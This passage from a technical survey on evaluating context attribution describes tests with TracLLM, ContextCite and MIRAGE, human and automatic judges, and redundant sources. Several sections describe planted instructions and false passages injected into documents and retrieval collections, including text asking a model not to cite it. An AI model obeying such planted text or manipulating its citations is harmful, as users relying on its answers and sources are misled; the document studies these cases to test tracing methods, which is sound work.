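Wang and colleagues also tested support without planting a source. For each query in a set from Natural Questions, they retrieved 50 texts, had Llama-3.1-8B answer, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the text that TracLLM ranked first supported the answer. It did in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, TracLLM may have been wrong, or Llama may have based its answer on a text that doesn't support it. Using a planted source that has passed the check avoids this ambiguity.

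### Kinds of plant

*Invented facts* are the easiest to validate, because the model can't have learned them in training. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100 questions with one invented statement each and 100 with three, mostly about personal preferences, such as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They hid the statements in a long context, repeating the single statement three times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, they ran TracLLM with $k=5$. Recall was 0.96 in both settings, and precision was 0.63 and 0.62. This precision is close to the maximum, because three statements usually fill only three or four of the five passages returned. Removing those five passages reduced answer accuracy from 0.76 and 0.73 to zero.

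*Altered facts* contradict something the model already knows, so the model may ignore them. Jiao and colleagues put altered facts into training data, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google. Llama-3.1-8B gave the altered answer 43.6% of the time after training with these facts and 1.9% of the time after training without them. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 13.6% and 0.8%. Jiao and colleagues kept only questions for which the model gave the altered answer in all five runs. An altered fact in a prompt needs the same filtering, but the answer shows whether the model followed the context or its memory.

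*Hidden instructions* tell the model to give a particular answer to a particular question. They can cause an answer without offering any evidence for it, so they separate contributive from corroborative attribution more sharply than a false statement does. However, they change what the test measures if the planted text is also written to influence the attribution method. Wang and colleagues tested *self-citation*, in which a language model names the passages behind its answer. With false passages planted among Natural Questions texts, GPT-4o's precision was 0.88, but it fell to 0.50 when the passages also included a request not to be cited. The second result measures resistance to manipulation at least as much as faithfulness.

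*Planting false passages in a retrieval collection* most closely resembles how a retrieval system might fail in practice. The search has to return the planted passage, which then competes with genuine passages about the same question. Each passage is usually one source, so it is clear which source to label. The drawback is that genuine passages can also lead the model to the wrong answer, as the Hotpot QA figures suggest.

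### The ContextCite tests

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported that ContextCite ranked planted text as the single most influential source more than 95% of the time. The sets behind this figure were small:

| Model and plant | Examples | Plant ranked first | Plant in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, computer-optimized text | 22 | 85% | 85% |
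| Llama-3-8B, computer-optimized text | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

Only the Llama set exceeds 95%. The three sets combined come to about 95%, but more than two thirds of the examples are from the Llama set. The results are good evidence that ContextCite can find a planted instruction, but they don't show how often it would succeed with other models or other kinds of planted text.

One of the misses on Phi-3-mini depended on the choice of target statement. The planted instruction was to mention 10-ball, a variety of pool, when answering a question about a Japanese player. The model wrote a mostly ordinary answer that mentioned 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the instruction in its top three but not first, which seems reasonable for the answer as a whole. If the target statement had been just the word "10-ball", the instruction would probably have ranked first.

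### The TracLLM tests

Wang and colleagues ran much larger tests in 2025, using long documents from three datasets in LongBench, a collection of tests for models that accept long inputs. NarrativeQA has questions about stories, MuSiQue has questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, and QMSum has meeting transcripts to summarize. Each dataset has 200 document-query pairs, but they used only the first 100 to save computation. The documents averaged 18,409 words in NarrativeQA, 11,214 in MuSiQue and 10,614 in QMSum.

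For each query, GPT-3.5 wrote an incorrect answer, and Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give that answer into the document at five random places. They divided the document into 100-word passages and labelled a passage as planted if it contained any part of an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the queries, and each attribution method selected five passages. The table shows precision and recall, separated by a slash.

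| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Single text contribution | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 |
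| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 |

The recall figures understate how well the methods did. Some instructions crossed the boundary between two passages, so there were more than five planted passages to find with five guesses. The ratio of precision to recall implies about six planted passages per document, which limits recall to roughly 0.8 on MuSiQue and QMSum and a little under 0.9 on NarrativeQA. TracLLM is close to these limits. The gradient method is hardly better than random guessing on MuSiQue, where a document has about 112 passages and random guesses would have a precision of about 0.05.

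For the retrieval tests, Wang and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and retrieved 50 texts for each question. Precision and recall are almost equal because there are five false passages and five guesses per question, so the table gives only recall.

| Method | Natural Questions | Hotpot QA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
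| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Self-citation | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single text contribution | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On MuSiQue, single text contribution has the same scores as TracLLM but takes 4 seconds per answer instead of 404. It does well because each planted instruction can produce the wrong answer on its own, which is what the method measures. Leave-one-out does badly because the other four copies of the instruction remain when it removes one. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator designed the planted text.

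Two further tests confirm this. With one planted instruction instead of five, TracLLM's average recall over the three long-document datasets was 0.93, against 0.84 for single text contribution. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini and pairs of planted texts that, much like the two heron sentences, produce the wrong answer only together. In long documents, single text contribution found 14% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 95%. In the retrieval setting, the figures were 36% and 91%.

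TracLLM outperforms the Shapley value mostly because the comparison limits computing time. Wang and colleagues used only five random orders to estimate the Shapley value on the long documents, so that it took about as long as TracLLM. With 20 orders, its precision on MuSiQue rose from 0.68 to 0.95, slightly above TracLLM's 0.94, but it took more than four times as long as TracLLM. The main comparison therefore shows which method finds the planted texts within a fixed computing time, but doesn't show that the Shapley value is a worse measure of importance.

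Source size also affected the scores. When Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on MuSiQue, its recall was 0.99 with paragraphs as sources and 0.54 with sentences. Removing the top five sentences still cut the rate of wrong answers from 0.77 to 0.01. A likely explanation is that the sentence splitter divided each instruction after the question it quoted, leaving the wrong answer in the second half. Removing that half would stop the instruction from working, but the test would count the other half as a miss. The labels mark the text the evaluator inserted, some of which may have had little effect.

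### Are plants too easy to find?

A planted text may be easier to find than ordinary evidence because it looks out of place or shares words with the answer. If so, a method could do well on the test without tracing anything the model did.

The simplest way to investigate is to include a method that never uses the model. On MuSiQue, Wang and colleagues used a separate embedding program to score each passage by its similarity to the answer. This had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, almost the same as ContextCite, which ran the model 500 times per answer. ContextCite's precision alone is therefore not evidence that it had traced the model's behaviour. TracLLM had a much higher precision of 0.94, so similarity doesn't explain all of its success.

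Wang and colleagues also tested less conspicuous wrong answers, which they made by changing a single word of the correct answer by hand, such as "ATS-6" to "ATS-5". TracLLM had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.69. This suggests that TracLLM doesn't need a conspicuous wrong answer to find the planted text, but there were only ten cases, and the planted text was still an instruction in the middle of an unrelated document.

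Jiao and colleagues found that earlier tests of tracing facts to training examples favoured simple word matching, because the examples labelled as correct often shared wording with the text being traced. To break this overlap, they altered the facts as described above, replacing the name of the entity in the supporting examples. The table shows the share of correct examples that each approach ranked in its top 50 out of 5,473 training examples.

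| Approach | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of the model's representations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Best attribution method | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

The change put word matching at a disadvantage, but on the largest model, similarity did about as well as the best attribution method. Replacing names removes one shortcut and leaves others, such as a shared topic or sentence pattern. Even word matching usually ranked at least one correct example near the top, so some overlap remained.

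Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, went further with FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, each with five questions whose answers are short phrases. They trained nine language models on the articles, asked them the questions, and tested whether various methods could find the article behind each response. Paraphrased versions of an article also counted as correct. The benchmark also includes *anti-documents*, which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or change the facts needed for the answers. A method that only detects similar text should rank anti-documents highly, which would lower its score.

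Li and colleagues also varied how they worded the questions. With plain questions, the best of eleven retrieval methods put a correct document in its top ten 55.7% of the time, averaged over the nine models. With indirect questions, which shared fewer words with the article, this fell to 12.0%. A scoring program that they had trained for the task, partly on anti-documents, reached 77.2% on plain questions and 17.7% on indirect ones. Plain questions evidently make the task much easier, even for a method designed to avoid shortcuts. On Llama-3.1-8B, one retrieval program found a correct document for 4.3% of the plain questions when it searched with the answer alone, and 33.3% when it searched with the question as well.

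That last comparison matters for context attribution because the instructions that Wang and colleagues planted repeat the question. Their similarity baseline compared passages only with the answer, so a baseline that also used the question might have found even more of the planted instructions.

The problem of shared words also applies to prompts, because it comes from the labels and the wording, whether the model read the text in training or in its context. The size of the effect may differ, since a training set contains thousands of candidate texts and a prompt perhaps a hundred, and text in the prompt usually influences an answer more directly. FakeWiki's labels identify the documents that support the answer, and Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is not a definitive claim about what caused the response. In a prompt, however, the evaluator can test the cause directly by removing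 the text.

Anti-documents could be even more useful in a prompt. For the heron question, the evaluator might add the sentence "The keeper of the Eastgate bridge owns an animal that visitors like to photograph". It resembles the question more than p2 does, but it doesn't name the animal. If removing it leaves the probability of "heron" at 0.90 and a method still ranks it above p2, the resemblance has distorted the ranking. Rewording the planted source so that it shares few words with the question would make similarity even less useful.

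Plants also tend to have unusually strong effects, and neither precaution helps with this. The with-and-without check keeps a plant only if it changes the answer, so it selects sources with large effects. For one of the Phi-3-mini sets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and kept the 22 that worked. The designer sentence in the original bridge example might fail this check, although removing it halves the probability of "1931".

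A guarantee for TracLLM has a similar restriction. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, TracLLM's top $k$ will include every responsible text if there are at most $k$ of them. The proof assumes either that the model gives the answer only when all the responsible texts are present, or that any one of them is enough. In both cases, irrelevant texts have a Shapley value of exactly zero and responsible ones have a positive value. Planted texts can nearly meet these conditions, but ordinary evidence often makes an answer only somewhat more likely. An evaluator could cover such cases by planting weaker evidence, such as a hint that raises the answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and using the measured change as the label.

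## Comparing attributions with human judgements

Planted texts have known effects, but they are artificial. For ordinary questions and documents, evaluators often ask people which sources support an answer, then check whether an attribution method picks the same ones. Agreement with people's choices measures plausibility, but researchers disagree about whether it is also evidence of faithfulness.

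### What annotators are asked

Annotators usually judge one passage at a time. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) gave raters a question, a system's answer and a passage, and asked "Is the answer attributed to the passage?" Three raters judged each example, and the majority vote became the label.

When raters can only answer yes or no, they have to decide how to label partial support. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. In its example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in a film. The cited passage names Ledger as one of the film's stars but doesn't mention Patrick.

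The sentences about the Eastgate bridge have the same problem. The question was when the bridge designed by Ada Holt opened, and s1 gives the year without naming the designer. A strict rater who sees s1 alone would say it doesn't support "1931", and would reject the other three sentences too. A lenient rater would accept s1 and s2. If annotators see the whole context and mark everything a reader needs, they will probably mark s3 as well, though some might mark only one of the two date sentences. Some datasets come with evidence marked in the text. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) uses several, including CoQA, a set of conversational questions with supporting sentences for each answer.

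### Turning labels into a score

Accuracy and F1 require a yes or no for each source, so the evaluator first has to choose a threshold for the attribution scores. Accuracy is the share of sources on which the method and the labels agree. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Average precision* uses the ranking and needs no threshold. If $G$ is the set of gold sources, the evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each position $k$ that holds a gold source, and averages these values:

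$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{k\,:\,\text{source at rank } k \,\in\, G} \text{precision@}k$$

Mean average precision is the mean of AP over all the answers in a dataset.

The table shows how well the bridge attributions match two sets of labels, one from lenient raters who judge each sentence separately and one from annotators who mark everything a reader needs. For accuracy and F1, a source counts as selected if its score is above zero. For AP, ties are broken at random.

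| Method | Measure | Gold sources s1, s2 | Gold sources s1, s2, s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | F1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | AP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | Accuracy | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | F1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | AP | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out's average precision rises from 0.50 to 0.91 even though the model and the scores stay the same. An evaluation should therefore report the exact question annotators answered.

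Accuracy can also be high for a method that has learned very little. Most retrieved passages don't support the answer, so a method that labels nearly every passage unsupportive will usually be right. Muller and colleagues trained the model mT5 on 250 of their labelled examples. In Japanese, its predictions matched the labels 94.5% of the time. But its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen supporting passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupportive one, was only 0.65, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. PaLM 2, trained on the same examples, had a similar accuracy of 96.4% but an AUROC of 0.96.

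### Agreement between annotators

If annotators often disagree with each other, a method is unlikely to match their labels closely, and small differences between methods' scores mean little. Evaluations should therefore report the agreement between annotators alongside the method's score.

Raw percentage agreement can mislead for the same reason accuracy can. Muller and colleagues report that raters working in the language of the question agreed with the majority vote between 86.0% (Japanese) and 91.9% (Bengali) of the time. With three raters and two options, at least two ratings always match the majority, so the share of ratings that match can't fall below two thirds. If three raters ignored the passages and said no at random 90% of the time, about 91% of their ratings would match the majority. The actual raters were surely more careful, but the percentages alone don't show this.

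*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between two annotators and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions from a collection of research papers. Two outside annotators judged whether the cited text supported each of 100 claims. They agreed on 94 claims, with a kappa of 0.81, which implies that they would have agreed on about 68 by chance. With four possible verdicts instead of two, they agreed on 91 claims and kappa fell to 0.74.

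Even when annotators agree closely, another group of people might choose different labels. Muller and colleagues collected a second set of labels by translating the questions, answers and passages into English for English-speaking raters. Depending on the language, the two sets differed on 4.1% to 10.5% of examples. One question was how many countries there are in the United States, and the system answered "50". English speakers accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, but Telugu speakers didn't. Muller and colleagues suggest that the English speakers read the question more loosely because they were familiar with American states.

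Labels are also more convincing when they come from people with no stake in the result, like the outside annotators above. In *LAQuer* (2025), which traces chosen parts of an answer to their sources, the researchers themselves labelled 160 outputs from the methods they were comparing.

### MIRAGE and XOR-AttriQA

Comparing a contributive method with human labels requires labelled answers from a model that the evaluator can run. If the model is no longer available, or only its owner can inspect it, the evaluator cannot find out what led it to write those answers.

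In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) tested their method, MIRAGE, on XOR-AttriQA, the dataset built by Muller and colleagues. They chose it because, to their knowledge, it was the only open dataset with human labels for retrieval-based answers from a publicly available model. Its roughly 10,000 examples are in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The answers come from CORA, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages in any language and writes a short answer in the language of the question.

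MIRAGE first measures how much removing the context changes the model's probabilities at each token of the answer. Where the change is large enough, it finds the token that the model would have preferred without the context. It then uses gradients to measure how strongly each context token affects the difference in probability between the original token and that alternative. Finally, it selects the three most influential context tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. One version sets the threshold for a large change using 142 human-labelled examples, and the other uses only the scores within each answer.

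The dataset didn't preserve the order in which CORA had received the documents, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them until CORA wrote the labelled answer again, up to a limit of 200 shuffles. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples, about 24%. The results may not hold for the rest, since the answers CORA could reproduce may be easier or less sensitive to document order.

They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter *entailment model*, which judges whether one text follows from another. TRUE works mainly in English, so they ran it on both the original text and machine translations. The table shows the percentage of examples on which each method agreed with the human labels.

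| Method | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 33.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| TRUE, translated to English | 82.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, no labels, top 5% | 81.7 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, threshold from labels, top 5% | 84.4 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

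TRUE's average differs greatly with and without translation. The averages for translated TRUE and for MIRAGE with and without labels lie within 3.3 points of each other, and each has a sampling error of roughly one point with 1,144 examples. MIRAGE without labels is slightly behind translated TRUE, and MIRAGE with labels is slightly ahead. In Japanese, MIRAGE with labels agreed with the majority label more often (91.4%) than the raters did (86.0%), although the raters' figure covers the whole dataset. This doesn't mean MIRAGE is a better judge than a person, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single rating and most passages are easy to reject.

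Muller and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline, which accepts a passage if it contains the answer word for word and rejects it otherwise. It averaged 87.8% accuracy over the five languages. When Qi and colleagues ran MIRAGE on the full dataset, forcing CORA to produce each labelled answer and testing one document at a time, the version with labels averaged 86.9%. They list the trained judges from Muller and colleagues alongside this figure but leave out the word-matching rule. That rule never uses CORA, yet it matched human judgements about as well as a method that examines CORA's internal computation, so high agreement on this dataset is little evidence that a method has traced anything inside the model.

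Qi and colleagues state that the comparison isn't meant "to claim optimal faithfulness", and they describe their tests on labelled data as measuring plausibility. Their main argument for MIRAGE's faithfulness is that it uses the model's own probabilities and gradients.

The two standards can give different results. In one example, the model wrote "According to a report from Science ABC", and MIRAGE cited two documents because the name appeared in both titles. Only one of them supports the rest of the sentence. The second citation is an error by the standard of support, but seeing the name in that title too may have made the model more likely to write it.

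In another example, according to a document, entering a code on the keypad stops an alarm that has gone off by accident. The model wrote that entering the code *prevents* false alarms. TRUE classified the document as support, while MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct. That is correct as a judgement of support, but the model probably took the keypad and the code from that document, so a contributive method should arguably have cited it, just as it should cite a sentence whose date the model misread.

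Few human-labelled datasets so far contain answers from a model that anyone can rerun. Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, which have hand-labelled sources but also supply the answers, so the model under test may never have written them on its own. *DocAttriBench* (2026) comes closer, using open models to answer questions about visual documents. Three annotators marked the evidence in 100 random examples from each of its source datasets, but most of its labels are machine-made and the human ones serve mainly to check them.

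### The case against human labels as ground truth

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that evaluations of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human gold labels. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Gold labels have a further problem because an attribution method also has to explain wrong answers, and there may be no good evidence for those to label.

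A model can also reach a right answer in a way that no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using a set of multiple-choice reading questions called RACE. They trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, to choose the right option given a document and a question, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model kept its original choice in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

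Human annotators would mark the question as essential, since a person can hardly answer a reading question without seeing it. But a faithful method would often have to score the question as unimportant, and a comparison with human labels would count this as a mistake. Some of the unchanged choices must be coincidence, but two unrelated guesses among four options match only a quarter of the time, far less than the observed 64.0%. The experiment shows that measuring agreement with people can penalise a faithful method. It used a small model trained for one exam format, so it doesn't show how often current language models answer without relying on the question.

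Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human explanations has some value. Many attribution methods never receive human labels, so if their scores resemble human explanations, the resemblance may come from the model's own reasoning. Agreement is therefore weak evidence for a method, while disagreement is little evidence against it. Agreement is even weaker evidence if word matching agrees with people about as well, as it does on XOR-AttriQA.

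Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the plausibility and faithfulness of eight attribution methods in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, using classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They measured plausibility by comparing the attributions with words that people had highlighted as important. To measure faithfulness, they gave the classifiers the same sentences in English and four other languages and checked whether each method gave matching words similar scores. The best-scoring methods for plausibility and faithfulness were different.

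This supports keeping the two apart, but Ju and colleagues describe a weakness in the faithfulness test. If a method's scores change between similar inputs, the method may be unreliable, or the model may have processed the inputs differently. LIME had a correlation of only 0.04 between languages, and it is hard to tell from the test which explanation applies.

### What a reader needs from a citation

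The main argument for human labels is that many users want to check whether a model's answer is right rather than learn how the model works, and for that they need a passage that supports the answer. Van Dort and Heuss point out that this matters most to people who rely on AI for information but can't easily assess the documents themselves.

Muller and colleagues took the answers from CORA that exactly matched the correct one and checked whether any passage in the context supported them. They found support for 93.1% of these answers in Telugu but only 53.1% in Japanese. For example, CORA correctly gave Burmese as the mother tongue of the Marma people, but the passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. A contributive method might well rank this passage first, and it could be right to do so, but a reader couldn't use the passage to check the answer.

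An external judge can help a reader find a passage that supports an answer, even without information about which passages caused it. CORA's top-ranked passage supported the answer 25.8% of the time on average. When an entailment model chose among the same passages, the share rose to 36.8%. The highest possible share was 41.3%, because the other answers had no supporting passage.

Attributions can be useful to people without being at all faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Agreement with human judgements is therefore a suitable test of citations that readers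 will use to verify answers, but not of faithfulness.

### Automatic judges

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often use a program to decide whether a source supports a statement. An entailment model takes the passage as its premise and a sentence such as "the answer to the question is 1931" as its hypothesis. Evaluators can also prompt a language model to make the judgement. Both methods test only corroborative attribution, so they have the same limits as human labels.

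On short answers, the best automatic judges come close to matching human judgements. In Muller and colleagues' tests, an entailment model working on English translations agreed with the human labels 91.2% to 95.1% of the time, depending on the language. PaLM 2 agreed 92.3% to 96.4% of the time after training on 250 examples. With four examples in the prompt instead of training, its agreement averaged 90.4%, but this fell to 80.2% when it was also prompted to reason step by step.

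Judges have more trouble with partial support. Hu and colleagues built a benchmark of 161,100 examples from a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts that link pairs of entities. They started with the facts that support an answer, then deleted one or more to create partial support, or replaced the answer with another entity of the same type to create a contradiction. A language model then turned the facts into text. All 25 judges they tested were poor at recognising partial support without special training. After training on the benchmark, most of the language-model judges had F1 scores above 0.90 on all four labels. This shows that the judges had learned this benchmark's categories, though Hu and colleagues also report that the trained judges beat earlier specialised ones on a different dataset.

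When an LLM judge and a human judge disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 systems' answers to 36 topics. GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed mostly about partial support. When they disagreed, a second, independent human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge. Some of the first judges had missed support because they hadn't read the passages carefully.

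An automatic judge can also fail because its input is truncated. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the first version of the judge saw only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. This cut off 49 of 50 sampled passages from one of the two systems compared, and the judge agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the 50. The other system's passages were short enough to fit within the limit, so the error favoured that system. The researchers found the problem because they had planned a human check in advance, requiring at least 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40.

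Agreement between two automatic judges is a poor substitute for comparison with human judgements. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to mark the tokens needed for each of 2,000 answers and reports a kappa of 0.89 between them. The two models may agree because both are right, or because similar training data gave them similar biases.

### Do judges transfer between datasets?

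*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) tested whether a judge that works well on one dataset can be trusted on another. It evaluated eight automatic judges, including word overlap, text similarity, entailment models and MiniCheck, a model designed to check claims against documents. It compared their scores with 1,610 human labels from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets, and 2,150 from a separate dataset, HAGRID. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge on 120 examples sampled from each of the four AttributionBench datasets. The table gives the AUROC for some of these judges.

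| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.731 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 | not tested |

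The entailment model was the best of the eight automatic scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. The scorers' rankings on these two datasets were negatively correlated (Kendall's tau = −0.64). Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as transferable if it stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four AttributionBench datasets, and none did. Four different scorers came first on at least one of eight further datasets (7,336 examples).

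Ding and colleagues leave open why the entailment model failed on LFQA. Long evidence is a more plausible cause than long answers alone, because the same model was the best on HAGRID, where answers are also long but the evidence consists of short quotations. LFQA's passages average 321 words. But doubling the model's maximum input length made no difference, and the model still did much better on AttributedQA than on ExpertQA when the passages were of similar length.

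They also tested the natural strategy of choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer's AUROC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. When they held out AttributedQA, for instance, this strategy selected BERTScore, which had an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.904 for the best scorer. When they held out LFQA, it selected the entailment model, which had 0.531, compared with 0.909 for the best. Using MiniCheck on every dataset would have given an AUROC only 0.044 below the best on average, but finding this out required labels from all four datasets.

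Claude's AUROC was never close to chance and was the highest on AttributedQA and ExpertQA. However, Claude cost about 100 times as much to run and gave no usable score for 72 of the 480 examples, which the figures in the table exclude. Counting each of these as an even guess lowers its AUROC to between 0.708 and 0.892 and puts it slightly behind the entailment model on AttributedQA.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 examples. Kappa between the two models was 0.83, but each had a kappa of only about 0.47 with the human labels. On Stanford-GenSearch, kappa between the models rose to 0.90, but their labels still differed from the human ones. The agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the HETA evaluation is therefore weaker evidence that their labels are right.

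The audit gives reason to doubt evaluations that depend on a single judge. Qi and colleagues had no human labels for long answers, so they used TRUE to compare MIRAGE with self-citation on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit. With the model Zephyr, MIRAGE's F1 score was 45.6, against 30.6 for self-citation. With LLaMA 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. Ding and colleagues didn't audit TRUE, but a different judge could easily reverse a gap as small as the one with LLaMA 2.

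Ding and colleagues recommend collecting human labels for a representative sample of the target dataset, comparing several judges on it, and reporting the uncertainty of the one chosen. They measured how well judges classify individual examples but didn't test whether changing the judge would change the ranking of complete systems. An evaluator can check this for attribution methods by ranking them twice on the labelled sample, once with the human labels and once with the judge's.

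## When several sources say the same thing

In the bridge example, s1 and s2 both give the year, and the model needs only one of them to answer "1931". This is called *redundancy*. When several sources contain the same information, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. Redundancy is common because articles restate their main point, search engines return several pages about the same event, and reports repeat the figures from their charts in the text. All the tests described so far can go wrong in such cases, and some can give a correct ranking the lowest possible score.

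### How copies defeat each test

Suppose $r$ sources each contain enough information for the answer. Removing fewer than $r$ of them changes nothing, so a method that correctly ranks all $r$ at the top has a top-k drop of zero whenever $k$ is below $r$. In the bridge example, the drop is 0 if either date sentence is removed alone and 2.77 if both are removed. With five copies, a test at $k=3$ would show no drop, and a random ranking would get the same score.

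LDS uses random removals, which seldom remove every copy of a fact. If each source stays with probability one half, all $r$ copies are removed with probability $2^{-r}$. This is 25% for two copies and about 3% for five, so with five copies, about 97 of 100 random subsets would show only how the model behaves when it still has the fact.

We can calculate how little those few subsets count. Let $q = 2^{-r}$ be the share of subsets that lack every copy, and suppose no other source has more than a tiny effect on the answer. A method that scores all the copies equally high, and everything else at random near zero, puts the subsets without the fact at the bottom, where they belong. It orders the rest no better than chance. In both rankings of the $m$ subsets, the average ranks of the two groups differ by $m/2$, so the covariance is $q(1-q)m^2/4$. Dividing by the variance of the ranks, which is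 about $m^2/12$, gives

$$\text{LDS} \approx 3q(1-q)$$

This value is 0.75 for a fact with a single source but 0.09 for a fact with five copies, even though the method has found every copy.

Methods that fit a linear formula to random ablations have a similar problem. Adding one copy raises the outcome only if the other $r-1$ copies are missing, which happens with probability $2^{-(r-1)}$. An ordinary least-squares fit therefore gives each copy a score of $2^{-(r-1)}$ times the fact's total effect. The table compares the scores for a fact whose total effect is 1.

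| Copies | Leave-one-out, each copy | Shapley value, each copy | Linear fit, each copy | Chance that all are missing | LDS for finding every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.09 |

ContextCite's fitting procedure also pushes small weights towards zero, so it may give some or all of the copies a weight of zero. With 32 ablations and five copies, there is a 36% chance that no ablation removes all five, in which case the data don't show that the fact mattered. Copies also break the condition that made a linear formula accurate in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' Antarctica example, because removing them together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

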